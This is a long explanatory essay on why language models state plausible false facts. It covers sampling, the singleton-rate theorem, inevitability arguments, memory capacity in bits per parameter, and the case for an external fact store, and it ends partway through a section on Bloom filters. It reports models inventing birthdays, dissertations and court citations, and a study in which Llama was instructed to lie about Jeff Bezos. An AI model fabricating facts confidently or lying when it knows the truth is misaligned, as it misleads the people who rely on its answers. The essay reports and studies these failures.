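# Factual hallucination in language models and the case for a separate memory

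## What a factual hallucination is

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text by predicting how a passage will continue. They sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently, an error that researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. On 11 May 2025, the researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

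The same researchers asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year 2002. DeepSeek's chatbot gave a different title and placed the degree at Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave a third title and placed it at MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong; Kalai finished in 2001. Each title is plausible for a machine-learning researcher, so a reader who did not already know the answer would have little reason to doubt it.

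OpenAI's summary of that paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". A factual hallucination is a plausible but false statement of fact that a model presents as true. This definition excludes gibberish, which isn't plausible, and fiction that a user asked for, which the model doesn't present as true. It also excludes hedged answers. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) points out that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims, and that a grader should not treat them as the same. A birthday makes a clean test because it is an arbitrary fact, meaning one that nobody can work out from other facts, such as the details of Kalai's career.

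### How a model produces a factual sentence

The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. DeepSeek's model, for example, receives the word DEEPSEEK as D, EEP, SEE and K. Each token becomes a long list of numbers, and those lists pass through a stack of layers. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, write the work of one layer as a sum:

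h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the list of numbers at one position in the text after layer l. The term a(l) comes from attention, a calculation that brings in information from earlier tokens, and m(l) comes from a small network that works on each position separately. Both calculations depend on the model's weights, also called parameters. These are the billions of numbers that training has adjusted, and they hold everything the model has learned.

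After the last layer, one more multiplication gives every token in the vocabulary a score, z. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), summing over every token j in the vocabulary

If there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the whole calculation again for the next token.

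Einstein's birthday appears in so much text that training can push nearly all the probability onto 14 March. For Kalai's birthday, the weights of DeepSeek-V3 evidently held the format of an answer (two digits, a hyphen, two more digits) but little that favoured the right date. Sampling from such a spread of probabilities produces a date, and sampling again produces another. "I don't know" is also a string of tokens with a probability, and it appears only if those tokens are sampled. The program never checks a date against a record of birthdays. It generates the invented date in the same way as Einstein's, and the two look the same on the screen.

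Kalai and colleagues trace the problem to what the weights are fitted to. They remark that human speakers also produce one word at a time, so this word-by-word procedure is not solely to blame.

That fitting happens in two stages. The first, pretraining, produces a base model. The developer's software runs through a large body of text and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each token that actually comes next. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 50% incurs a penalty of about 0.7 and a probability of 1% incurs 4.6. OpenAI points out that the text has no labels marking statements true or false. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of research on fact-checking, also traces hallucination to training that favours fluent, coherent text and has no explicit mechanism for telling truth from falsehood. Cleaner text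 would not fully solve this problem, for statistical reasons that Kalai and colleagues explain. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant, often by rewarding answers that people or automatic graders rate highly.

Post-training is also where a developer can encourage abstention, which means declining to answer or responding "I don't know". OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone the older model comes out slightly ahead. The hallucination rate reverses that order: it is the share of questions not answered correctly on which a model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, and it works out at about 99% for o4-mini and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.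 (OpenAI itself uses the phrase for the plain error rate, 75% and 26%.)

A related property is calibration, the agreement between the probability a model gives its answers and how often they are right. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a weather forecaster, whose 70% forecasts of rain should be followed by rain about 70% of the time. Calibration does not prevent hallucination by itself. A model with no information about Kalai's birthday could be perfectly calibrated by giving every date a probability of 1 in 365, but if it then drew a date, it would be wrong 364 times out of 365. To avoid hallucinating, it would also have to abstain.

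A model can use knowledge supplied in the prompt as well as knowledge stored in its weights. Liu and colleagues describe a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. The model had only its weights to draw on. If the user had pasted the Nobel announcement into the prompt, the model could have used attention to copy Fosse's name from it. Retrieval automates this step. A program fetches text or records from an external source and gives them to the model before it answers. The source may be an external memory, which is a store of facts outside the weights that people or programs can read, correct and delete from directly. Facts in the weights are harder to read, correct or delete because the weights have no single entry for a fact such as Kalai's date of birth.

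### Errors with other causes

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for more than invented facts. Liu and colleagues trace it to work on machine translation around 2019, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then used it for anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. These definitions can conflict. Suppose a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. Liu and colleagues expect a summarisation researcher to call this a hallucination and a researcher on general question answering to disagree.

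The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses "factuality hallucination" for text that conflicts with the world and "faithfulness hallucination" for text that conflicts with the prompt or the model's own earlier output. The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) separates hallucination from factuality altogether, and its new tasks compare a model's output with the model's training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the same split, citing the argument that judging factuality requires an outside authority. This split is reasonable for a benchmark, but people who rely on a model's answers mostly care whether those answers match the world. A factual hallucination is text that conflicts with the world. A summary that turns a company's missed earnings forecast into a success is a different failure, because the correct fact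 was already in the prompt and more facts would not have helped.

A separate memory would not necessarily help with errors that a model has learned, either. Training text contains misconceptions that a model can repeat, and a store of facts copied from the same bad source would contain them too. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) distinguish these consistent errors from confabulations, which are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D, under identical instructions. Kalai's three birthdays follow the same pattern. Asking again doesn't always reveal a confabulation, because software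 that always took the most probable token would return the same invented birthday every time.

Faulty reasoning is a different kind of error. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. The prompt contained all the necessary information, but the model received the word as four tokens rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. A better procedure fixed the error without any new facts.

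Lying requires that the truth be available to the model. Huan and colleagues told a small Meta model, Llama-3.1-8B, to answer untruthfully who Jeff Bezos is, and it said he was a line cook from New Orleans. When they switched off 20 of its 1,024 attention heads, components that their experiments had tied to lying, the model answered the same prompt by saying he was the founder of Amazon, so the fact had been in its weights. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy across many models and found that larger ones were more accurate but no more honest, so progress on one does not seem to lead to progress on the other.

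Hallucination is harder to distinguish from other errors when training has rewarded confident answers regardless of uncertainty. Liu and colleagues classify the resulting mistakes as incentive errors rather than hallucinations, while Kalai and colleagues treat such rewards as the main reason hallucinations persist after post-training. Kalai and colleagues' usage is more practical, because someone who receives a wrong date cannot tell what caused the mistake.

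### Two documented cases

The best-known examples come from court filings. In 2023, two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim in New York, filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and opposing counsel challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

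The Paris-based researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes cases in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, and some in which AI use remained an allegation. It excludes inventions that nobody caught. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 2,334 on 23 November 2026. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

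The quarterly counts for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 to 376, and stood at 117 a little over halfway through the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and told Robert that he does not think there are that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but the decline could be partly due to delays in finding cases. If the quarters go by the date of the decision, 944 of the cases date from before 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported only 712 from the same database in late December, so Charlotin evidently kept finding older decisions after that, and the counts for recent quarters may rise too.

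The other case involved professionals who had the means to check their sources. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte in December 2024 to review a system used to enforce the obligations of jobseekers on benefits. The final report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists. Crawford had published blog posts with similar titles and a book called *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*. A journal article credited to Carolyn Adams also appears not to exist, and Fortune (2025) reported a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, alerted the press.

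Deloitte acknowledged that it had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and that this had likely contributed to the errors. The department demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. CFO Dive reported that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000, roughly 22% of a contract originally worth about A$440,000. Deloitte maintains that the corrections did not change its findings or recommendations.

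A citation is arbitrary, like a birthday. Crawford's field of work doesn't determine the title of a book or the pages to cite, and a search of a library catalogue would have exposed both inventions. Kalai and colleagues note that a system that never hallucinates would be easy to build. It could use a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and respond "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be useless for most of what people want from a chatbot. OpenAI holds that hallucinations are not inevitable even in language models, because a model can abstain when uncertain.

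Can developers train a single network to stop stating false facts while keeping it useful, or does reliable accuracy require a separate store of facts that the network consults and people can check?

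## Why learning from text produces false facts

Errors in the training text are one cause of false statements, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained base model will generate false statements even if every statement in its training text is true.

The proof has to account for error-free models, which do exist. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, and neither would one that recited random passages of its error-free training text. Both would fail at the goal of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of text in general, including text outside the training set. A model that matched those probabilities perfectly would also make no errors, but training it would require a prohibitively large amount of text.

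### From generating to classifying

The central idea is that generating true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. In what Kalai and colleagues call the Is-It-Valid problem, a classifier has to label plausible statements as valid or invalid. Half are true statements from the same source as the training text, and half are false ones picked uniformly at random. Some cases are easy, such as telling "Greetings" from "Greatings", and some are very hard, such as judging whether a stranger was born on 29 August.

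Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. Let E be the number of possible false statements. If the model gives a statement a probability above 1/E, the classifier labels it valid, and otherwise invalid. The theorem ties this classifier's mistakes to the falsehoods that the same model generates:

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − V/E − δ

Generation error is the share of the model's output that is false, V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration.

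The uninformed model from earlier gives each of 365 possible birthdays a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date invalid. It is right about all the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so its classification error is 1/2. With V/E at 1/364 and δ at zero, the generation error must be at least 363/364. The actual generation error is 364/365, which is less than 0.00001 higher.

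The factor of two arises because true and false statements each make up half of the test. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model must have given it a probability above 1/E. That statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so the model generates it at least twice as often as the test contains it. The classifier can also reject true statements, which happens when the model gives them a probability of at most 1/E. A calibrated model gives all statements below this threshold, taken together, about as much probability as real text does. Very little of that probability can go to true statements, because there are only V of them and each gets at most 1/E, so the rest goes to false ones. Since true statements fill only half of the test, the probability of generating a false statement is again about twice the classification error.

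V/E is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones, as with dates. For a true-or-false question, V and E are about equal and the bound is useless, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple choice.

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in real text. If they make up 60% of the model's output and 50% of real text, δ is 0.1. δ is a weak measure of calibration because it uses a single threshold. A model can have a δ of zero without knowing anything, as the model that spread its probability over 365 dates did.

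Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, and a little calculus shows why. Take a trained model, multiply the probability of every statement above the threshold by a factor s, and rescale so that all the probabilities still add up to one. Apart from a constant, the average training penalty is then

−P log s + log(1 + (s − 1)Q)

where Q is the model's total probability for the statements above the threshold and P is their total in real text. At s = 1 the slope of this expression is Q − P, and the size of that slope is δ. If δ is not zero, a slight change in s would lower the penalty, so training has not yet reached a minimum. The argument assumes that training does reach one, and that the network is flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit the argument. The base model was well calibrated, and it became less so after reinforcement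 learning, a kind of post-training that rewards good answers.

### Facts that appear only once

Classification is easy when there is a pattern to learn, which is why models seldom misspell words, but arbitrary facts have no pattern. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the year *The Shining* came out. No rule determines that it was 1977, so a model can learn the year only through repetition.

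Kalai and colleagues represent such facts as a set of questions. Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from the possible answers, independently of the answers to other questions. The training text consists of N examples, each pairing a question with its correct answer or "I don't know". Some questions, like when Einstein's birthday is, appear often, while others appear once, perhaps in an obituary, and many never appear.

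A model can only guess at answers that its training text never gave, so the proof requires an estimate of how often such questions will arise. Nobody can count unseen questions directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate their share, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. An example removed at random will be absent from the remaining examples only if it appeared exactly once, so the fraction of examples that appeared exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next example will be new. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings were of species seen only once, the next sighting has about a 20% chance of being a new species.

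For training text, this fraction is the singleton rate, the number of questions answered exactly once divided by N. ("I don't know" does not count as an answer, but those examples do count towards N.)

The rest of the proof depends on the order of events. Training never touched the correct answer to an unseen question, so the mathematics stays the same if the random draw of that answer happens after training has finished. Suppose the classifier accepts some fraction q of the possible answers as valid. It will reject the correct answer with probability 1 − q and accept a random wrong one with probability q. The test contains equal numbers of each, so the classifier errs half the time on unseen questions, whatever q is. Doubling this gives a generation error about equal to the share of questions that are unseen, which the singleton rate estimates. With a probability of at least 99%,

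error ≥ singleton rate − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The 2 appears because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know". The term with N allows for chance, since a finite training text may contain unusually many or few singletons.

For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates. If the singleton rate is 0.20 and the model is perfectly calibrated, the bound depends only on the amount of training text:

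| Training examples (N) | 2/364 | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.329 | no bound (the result is negative) |
| 1 million | 0.005 | 0.118 | about 0.08 |
| 100 million | 0.005 | 0.015 | about 0.18 |

Kalai and colleagues offer a simpler rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The table shows that the theorem's bound approaches roughly this rate when the training text is very large, but guarantees nothing when the text is small.

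A model can answer every singleton correctly and still be consistent with the theorem. Kalai and colleagues construct an algorithm that memorises every answer in the training text, including those that appear once. On unseen questions, it either abstains or picks an answer at random, and it abstains exactly as often as real text does. The algorithm is perfectly calibrated, and all of its errors are on questions that the training text never answered. With 100 million birthday examples, its error rate is at most about 0.20. This is close to the lower bound of 0.18, so there is little room to improve the bound for calibrated models.

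The same algorithm shows why developers can't fix the problem just by adding "I don't know" to the training text. A calibrated model abstains on a question about as often as the people who wrote the text did. Those people abstained when they didn't know the answer, and the gaps in their knowledge have no particular connection to the gaps in the model's training.

Real text should produce more errors than this idealised kind. Kalai and colleagues assume that each fact is always written the same way, and they expect more hallucinations when the wording varies. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) likewise notes that false continuations can become more probable than correct ones when the correct facts are rare or worded inconsistently.

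The theorem grew out of an earlier one in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which covers models that generate statements unprompted and leaves out abstention. Kalai and Vempala call the singleton rate the monofact rate. Their main example is posts reporting who ate what for lunch, when, where and why. If half of these posts describe a lunch that nobody mentions again, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. The earlier theorem needs an extra assumption, that no unseen statement is vastly more probable than the average unseen one.

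### Testing the singleton prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction on bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it and are small enough to train by the thousand. The training facts were lists of six items from the film database IMDb: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. Each model learned from 10,000 lists and then generated 10,000 more. Any generated list that was not a true fact counted as a hallucination. Miao and Kearns controlled the singleton rate by making some facts more frequent than others.

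As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false lists rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Perfectly calibrated models would have ended up near 100%, but the bound allows for this difference because the models' miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns found that the relationship varied considerably with the type of model and data, so they use the theorem as a qualitative guide, not to predict error rates.

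If miscalibration lowers the minimum error, a developer might deliberately add some. Miao and Kearns did this by repeating a small part of the training data, as little as 5%, which makes a model overconfident about the repeated examples. Hallucination fell by up to 40% and accuracy held steady. They also fine-tuned larger models, of the kind used in today's chatbots, on short biographies. Repetition reduced hallucination by a statistically significant amount in six of the eight configurations they tested.

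*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a replication that found a smaller benefit. Repetition reduced hallucination modestly, and more repetition did not always reduce it further. The same experiment miscalibrated bigram models in another way, by adding the kind of random noise that developers use to protect personal data in training, and hallucination rose as the noise increased. Miscalibration only lowers the minimum amount of hallucination that the theorem guarantees, so a badly miscalibrated model can still hallucinate far more than that minimum.

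Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their paper, that Miao and Kearns's work largely corroborates the theory. It does, although the listed reviewers of that work were A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, who share initials and employers with Kalai and Vempala. A more important limitation is that Miao and Kearns used bigram models and fine-tuning, and did not measure how often facts recur in the pretraining text of a large commercial model.

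### Errors that have nothing to do with rare facts

Anything that makes valid statements hard to recognise adds to generation error, so the classification argument applies well beyond birthdays. Sometimes the model is simply unsuited to the task. Trigram models, which dominated in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the previous two. Give one the sentence "She lost it and was completely out of", and then the same sentence beginning with "He". The last two words are identical, so the model has no way to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". For questions with C choices and one correct answer, Kalai and colleagues prove that

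error ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × lowest classification error possible for that type of model

There are two choices, and a trigram model's classification error is at least 1/2, so it must get at least half of these sentences wrong, however much text it learns from. DeepSeek-V3 miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK is a modern example.

Other questions have answers that no feasible computation can find. Suppose a model is given an encrypted message and must produce the original without the secret key. If the encryption is secure, no efficient program can tell the right message from a random one noticeably better than chance. A calibrated model trained on correct decryptions will then almost always produce a wrong one. With a million possible messages, the theorem implies an error rate above 99.999%. A store of facts would help only if it contained the key or the message.

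Kalai and colleagues also list unfamiliar prompts as a cause of errors. For example, the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may be rare enough in training text that some models get it wrong. False training data, which their proofs exclude, should raise error rates further. Post-training reduces some of the errors that models copy from such data, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

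### Whether hallucination is inevitable

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use the theory of computation to argue that no language model can be free of hallucination. They treat the truth as a function, f, that gives the one correct output for every possible input. This function can be any that a computer program could calculate. They define a language model as a program that always finishes and gives an output. The model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, there is some input for which its output differs from f's.

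The proof uses diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. We can number every model in some family, at every stage of training, as 0, 1, 2 and so on, and number all possible inputs the same way. We then define f so that its output on input 0 differs from model 0's, its output on input 1 differs from model 1's, and so on. Every model is then wrong on at least one input. If we instead make f's output on each input differ from the outputs of all models numbered up to and including that input's number, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. A single model counts as a family of one, so the result holds for any architecture and any method of training on examples.

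The proof is valid, but whereas Kalai and colleagues draw the correct answers at random, Xu and colleagues choose them to contradict what each model would output. Their theorem establishes that such a truth function exists for any model, but it gives no reason to think that birthdays or court decisions behave like one. Xu and colleagues argue that the result applies to the real world because their formal world is part of it, but this shows only that no model can be right about everything a computer could calculate.

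A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still be wrong very rarely. If users asked the first question on an infinite list half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and so on, a model that failed on every question after the twentieth would err about once in a million questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this distinction.

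Kalai and colleagues respond to claims that hallucination is inevitable with the database-and-calculator system described earlier, which never states a falsehood because it abstains whenever it has no stored or calculated answer. This system would still hallucinate under Xu and colleagues' formal definition, which includes any output that differs from f's one correct output, as "I don't know" usually does. In their discussion, though, Xu and colleagues grant that a model that never answers never hallucinates. Their claim is about models that keep answering questions outside their training data.

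The database-and-calculator system is also consistent with Kalai and colleagues' bound, because it is badly miscalibrated. The extreme case is a model that always abstains. If real text answers 90% of questions, this model's δ is 0.9, because it puts all its probability on "I don't know" where real text puts 10%. Twice its classification error is also 0.9, so the two cancel and the bound allows an error rate of zero.

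Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, and even then the proof depends on calibration and on facts missing from the training text. Post-training can deliberately break the calibration. In the 2026 version of the paper, they write that models with good post-training should be poorly calibrated in this sense, since they should abstain where ordinary text would supply an answer. In practice, however, the usual ways of scoring models reward guessing.

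A developer can also supply missing facts by letting the model consult a search engine or database. Xu and colleagues concede that their main theorem does not apply to such a model, because it gets information about f from outside its training examples. They regard it as an open problem whether this approach works at scale. It can't supply a birthday that nobody has recorded, so the model still needs to abstain when asked for one.

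A database may also help with facts that the training text repeats many times, such as the titles of books and articles. Kalai and Vempala point out that authors advertise their work, so a title tends to appear on personal web pages, in CVs and in several indexes. The singleton rate for titles should therefore be low, and the theorem gives no reason to expect models to invent them, yet models have invented many. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a possible cause, because even a model with far more weights than there are articles must use those weights to encode many other kinds of information. They think this justifies consulting a database while generating text, even one that contains only the training data. Kalai and colleagues agree that a neural network is less reliable for recalling titles than a database of titles built from the same text.

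## How many facts a model's weights can hold

A model can get a fact wrong even when its training text stated that fact many times, as with the titles of books and articles. Kalai and Vempala suggested that the cause is limited capacity. This is a separate problem from missing data, because more text can supply missing facts but also gives the model more to store.

### Bits per parameter

Researchers measure this capacity in bits. One bit distinguishes between two possibilities, so a fact with V equally likely values takes log2 V bits. A birthday has 365 possible values and takes about 8.5 bits. A passport number takes more because it has far more possible values.

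Much later work starts from a measurement by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) in *Physics of Language Models*. They generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, choosing each person's date of birth, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and gender at random, so a model could only answer correctly by storing these facts. The six facts come to 47.6 bits per person, of which the date of birth (including the year) accounts for 16.

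They then trained versions of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, with between 1 million and 500 million parameters. They estimated how much a model had stored from the training penalty on the factual words alone. There were 200 possible birth cities, so a model that had stored nothing about them would give the right one a probability of 1/200 and be missing all 7.6 bits, while a model that gave it a probability of 1 would be missing none.

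When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and none exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, enough for about 294 million of these imaginary people or 1.8 billion simple facts. Allen-Zhu and Li think this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, although they base this on a rough guess about how much knowledge the 20.5 billion words in those sources contain.

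Real training text contains junk, which can greatly reduce how much useful knowledge a model stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven junk tokens for every useful one, and each useful fact appeared 100 times, their models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without junk. Adding a marker to the useful text, similar to a web page's domain name, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. When each fact appeared 1,000 times, the loss was only a factor of 1.3, even without the marker.

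Later estimates vary with what the model has to memorise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences of tokens and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. More precise weights added little capacity: doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with randomly labelled examples and found 0.78 bits per parameter. The newest estimate, from Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, is 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. A transformer is a network built from layers of attention, and is the type today's chatbots use.

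| Estimate | What the models memorised | Bits per parameter | Simple facts in 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | Biographies | 2 | 1.8 billion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | Biographies | 1 | 0.9 billion |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | 3.6 | 3.2 billion |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 | 0.7 billion |
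| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts about made-up entities | 2.04 to 2.19 | 1.8 to 1.9 billion |

The last column assumes 7.9 bits per fact, the average in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies.

Basareh and colleagues present their work as evidence that models may hold much more than earlier studies suggested. They looked for the narrowest one-layer network that could memorise a set of facts perfectly, where width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. For 49,920 facts, the layer itself had just 4,617 parameters, but the network also needed a table giving each of the 16,640 entities its own list of numbers. That table had about 316,000 parameters, or 99% of the total. When every parameter is counted, the capacity is back to about 2 bits per parameter, so the result changes where in the network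 the facts sit but does little to raise the overall limit.

### Weights against look-ups

*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) proves that there is a limit to how many facts a model's weights can hold, and that a model with access to a database can avoid it. In the paper, a fact consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as "Thierry de Sienne, birthplace, Germany".

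The proof of the limit is a counting argument. If a network has P parameters of b bits each, there are at most 2^(bP) ways to set them, so the network can become at most that many different models. Now count the possible sets of facts. If an attribute a can take V(a) values, multiplying these numbers together gives the possible combinations for one person, and raising the product to the power N gives the combinations for N people. A network that can learn any of these sets needs at least one setting of its weights for each. Taking logarithms gives

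P ≥ (N/b) × Σ log2 V(a), summing over the attributes

Houliston and colleagues' test data has 7 possible birthplaces, 16,800 dates of birth, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, so recording all four facts takes 31.2 bits per person. By the theorem, a model with 16-bit parameters needs at least two parameters per person. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, it would need about 16. Either way, the number of parameters needed is proportional to the number of people.

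The bound assumes that every combination of facts is possible. Real facts are often related, which makes them easier to compress. When Houliston and colleagues made members of the same family more likely to share a birthplace, address and occupation, the models needed fewer parameters. Compression helps little with birthdays or page numbers, which are mostly unrelated to other facts.

Their second theorem concerns a model that can query a database. They show how to build a transformer with at most eight layers that answers any number of these questions:

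1. Attention heads recognise the fixed wording around the name, as in "Where was ... born?", and record which attribute the question is about.
2. The model writes the start of a query, "FIND birthplace FOR", and copies the name from the question.
3. The database returns "Germany", and the model copies that into its answer.

None of these steps depends on how many people are in the database, so the model can handle unlimited names and values. But the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of attributes, which limits how many kinds of question the model can answer.

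The proof assumes that questions follow fixed templates, that the exchange fits within the text the model can process at once, and that the database holds the right answer and returns it whenever the query is well formed. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. The later conference version is titled *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*, which is fair as long as "scalable" refers to the number of parameters, since the facts still take up space in the database.

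Experiments with very small transformers (2,000 to 600,000 parameters) suggest that training can find such weights. To recall at least 95% of the facts from its weights, a model needed about 8 more parameters for each additional fact. At 7.8 bits per fact, this is just under 1 bit per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's result for 100 exposures. For models with a database, the number of parameters needed also grew with the number of facts, but levelled off after about 1,000 facts.

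The levelling-off coincided with a change in what the models learned. With fewer than 1,000 facts, models memorised the answers even though they had a database, and on a new database they did worse than a program that always gives the same answer. With more facts, they learned to write queries, which also worked on databases they had never seen. A model with access to a store of facts therefore learns to use it only if training makes memorisation harder than looking things up.

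Houliston and colleagues also taught new facts to existing models with up to 8 billion parameters. Memorising the facts lowered the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible end to a passage. Small models' scores fell the most, but even larger models' scores fell beyond 10,000 facts. Learning to query a database left the scores almost unchanged, and took fewer than 20 training steps once there were enough facts to prompt that learning. After training, though, answering from the weights takes less time and computation, because the model doesn't have to write a query and wait for a reply.

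### Why limited space leads to false facts

Limited space explains why a model lacks some facts, but not why it states false ones instead of answering that it doesn't know. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, prove that under certain conditions, forgetting some facts and answering "I don't know" when asked about them is not the best use of limited space.

Guo and Li treat factual memory as a test of membership in a set. The model is given plausible claims, such as every pairing of a person with a date, of which a few are facts. It has to score each claim from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to be a fact. Guo and Li assume the most favourable conditions, in which the training data contain no errors, training finds the best possible weights, and any claim outside the known facts counts as false, so no fact is missing from the data. Kalai and colleagues' theorem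 depends on missing facts, so it can't account for errors under these conditions.

Computer scientists have worked on a version of this problem since 1970, when Burton Bloom described what is now called a Bloom filter. It starts as a row of zeros. To store an item, a program runs it through several scrambling functions, each of which picks a position in the row, and sets those positions to 1. To check an item later, the program looks at the positions the same functions pick. If any of them is still 0, the item is not in the set. If they are all 1, the item is probably in the set, but storing other items may have set those positions to 1. A Bloom filter therefore accepts every item in the set and some items outside it, and it accepts more of those outside items when it has less space.

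Suppose a filter accepts every fact and wrongly accepts a share ε of the false claims. Then it needs at least

log2(1/ε) bits per fact

This is because the filter narrows the possibilities for a fact from all the plausible claims to the share ε that it accepts. Narrowing them by a factor of 1/ε takes log2(1/ε) bits.

At ε = 1%, the minimum is 6.6 bits per fact. For birthdays, a memory of this size would accept each person's true date along with about 3.6 of the 364 wrong ones. Anyone who picked one of the accepted dates at random would usually be wrong. Storing the date outright would take 8.5 bits, so the errors come from saving about 2 bits per person. (The formula is exact only when facts are a vanishingly small share of plausible claims. With one true date in 365, the minimum is slightly lower.)

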